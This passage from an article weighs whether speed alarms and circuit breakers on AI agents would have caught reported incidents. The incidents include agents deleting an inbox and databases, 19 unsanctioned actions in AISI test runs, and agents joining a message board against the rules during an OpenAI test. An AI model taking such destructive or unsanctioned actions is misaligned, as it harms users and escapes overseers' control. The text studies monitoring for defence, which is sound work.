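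Yue was already watching the agent, so she didn't need a speed alarm. She needed more time and a stop button that worked from her phone. A circuit breaker that tripped after ten deletions in a minute would have stopped the agent before she left her chair. It would also have interrupted an approved deletion of 400 newsletters, but pressing "continue" would have taken little effort.

### How the cases compare

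The judgements below concern what a velocity limit could plausibly have done, since nobody tested one in any of these incidents.

| Case | Actions and pace | Would a velocity limit have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory outage, July 2026 | Sustained traffic that brought down the service | Yes. A cap could have prevented the outage, and an alarm could have led to an earlier investigation |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | About 17,600 recovered actions in 4.5 days, or 2.7 a minute | A limit on each agent would have done little. An alarm on all the agents' traffic might have given a warning, and a strict cap on it might have bought time |
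| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Thousands of requests, often several a second | A cap would have slowed it. An alarm would have shown automation, but not espionage |
| AISI test runs, 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Probably not |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | The access itself was the problem | Probably not |
| Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions | One command in each case | No. The agents needed narrower permissions |
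| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Many deletions in quick succession | Yes, by slowing the harm. She had already noticed it |

These cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong with agents, because people only report incidents they notice. A fast attack or a deleted database is easier to notice than an agent that changes one record a day, so the sample may overrepresent database deletions and make harmful agents look faster than they usually are.

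Better reporting would reduce this problem. The Decoder reports that METR, which had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. But even a complete record of harmful sessions would not show how often speed alarms are false, because that depends on how fast agents work in harmless sessions. Companies rarely publish those speeds.

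OpenAI may have the data for a much better test. It gave the same set of tasks to tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the message board. Wijk and colleagues received records only for agents that had used the board or showed other signs of involvement, so they couldn't compare these agents with the rest. If OpenAI can recover the times of individual actions, researchers could check whether the agents that joined were working faster than the others before they first wrote to the board.

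Even a mediocre alarm could be useful in a group like this. Suppose there were 20,000 agents, so that 6% of them joined the board. If an alarm caught 60% of those agents and went off for 1% of the others, about 79% of its alerts would be correct. With the same accuracy but only 1 unsafe session in 10,000, as in the earlier example, about 0.6% of its alerts would be correct. A speed alarm might therefore be worth having in a hacking test where agents often break the rules, even if it would be a nuisance in an office where they almost never do.
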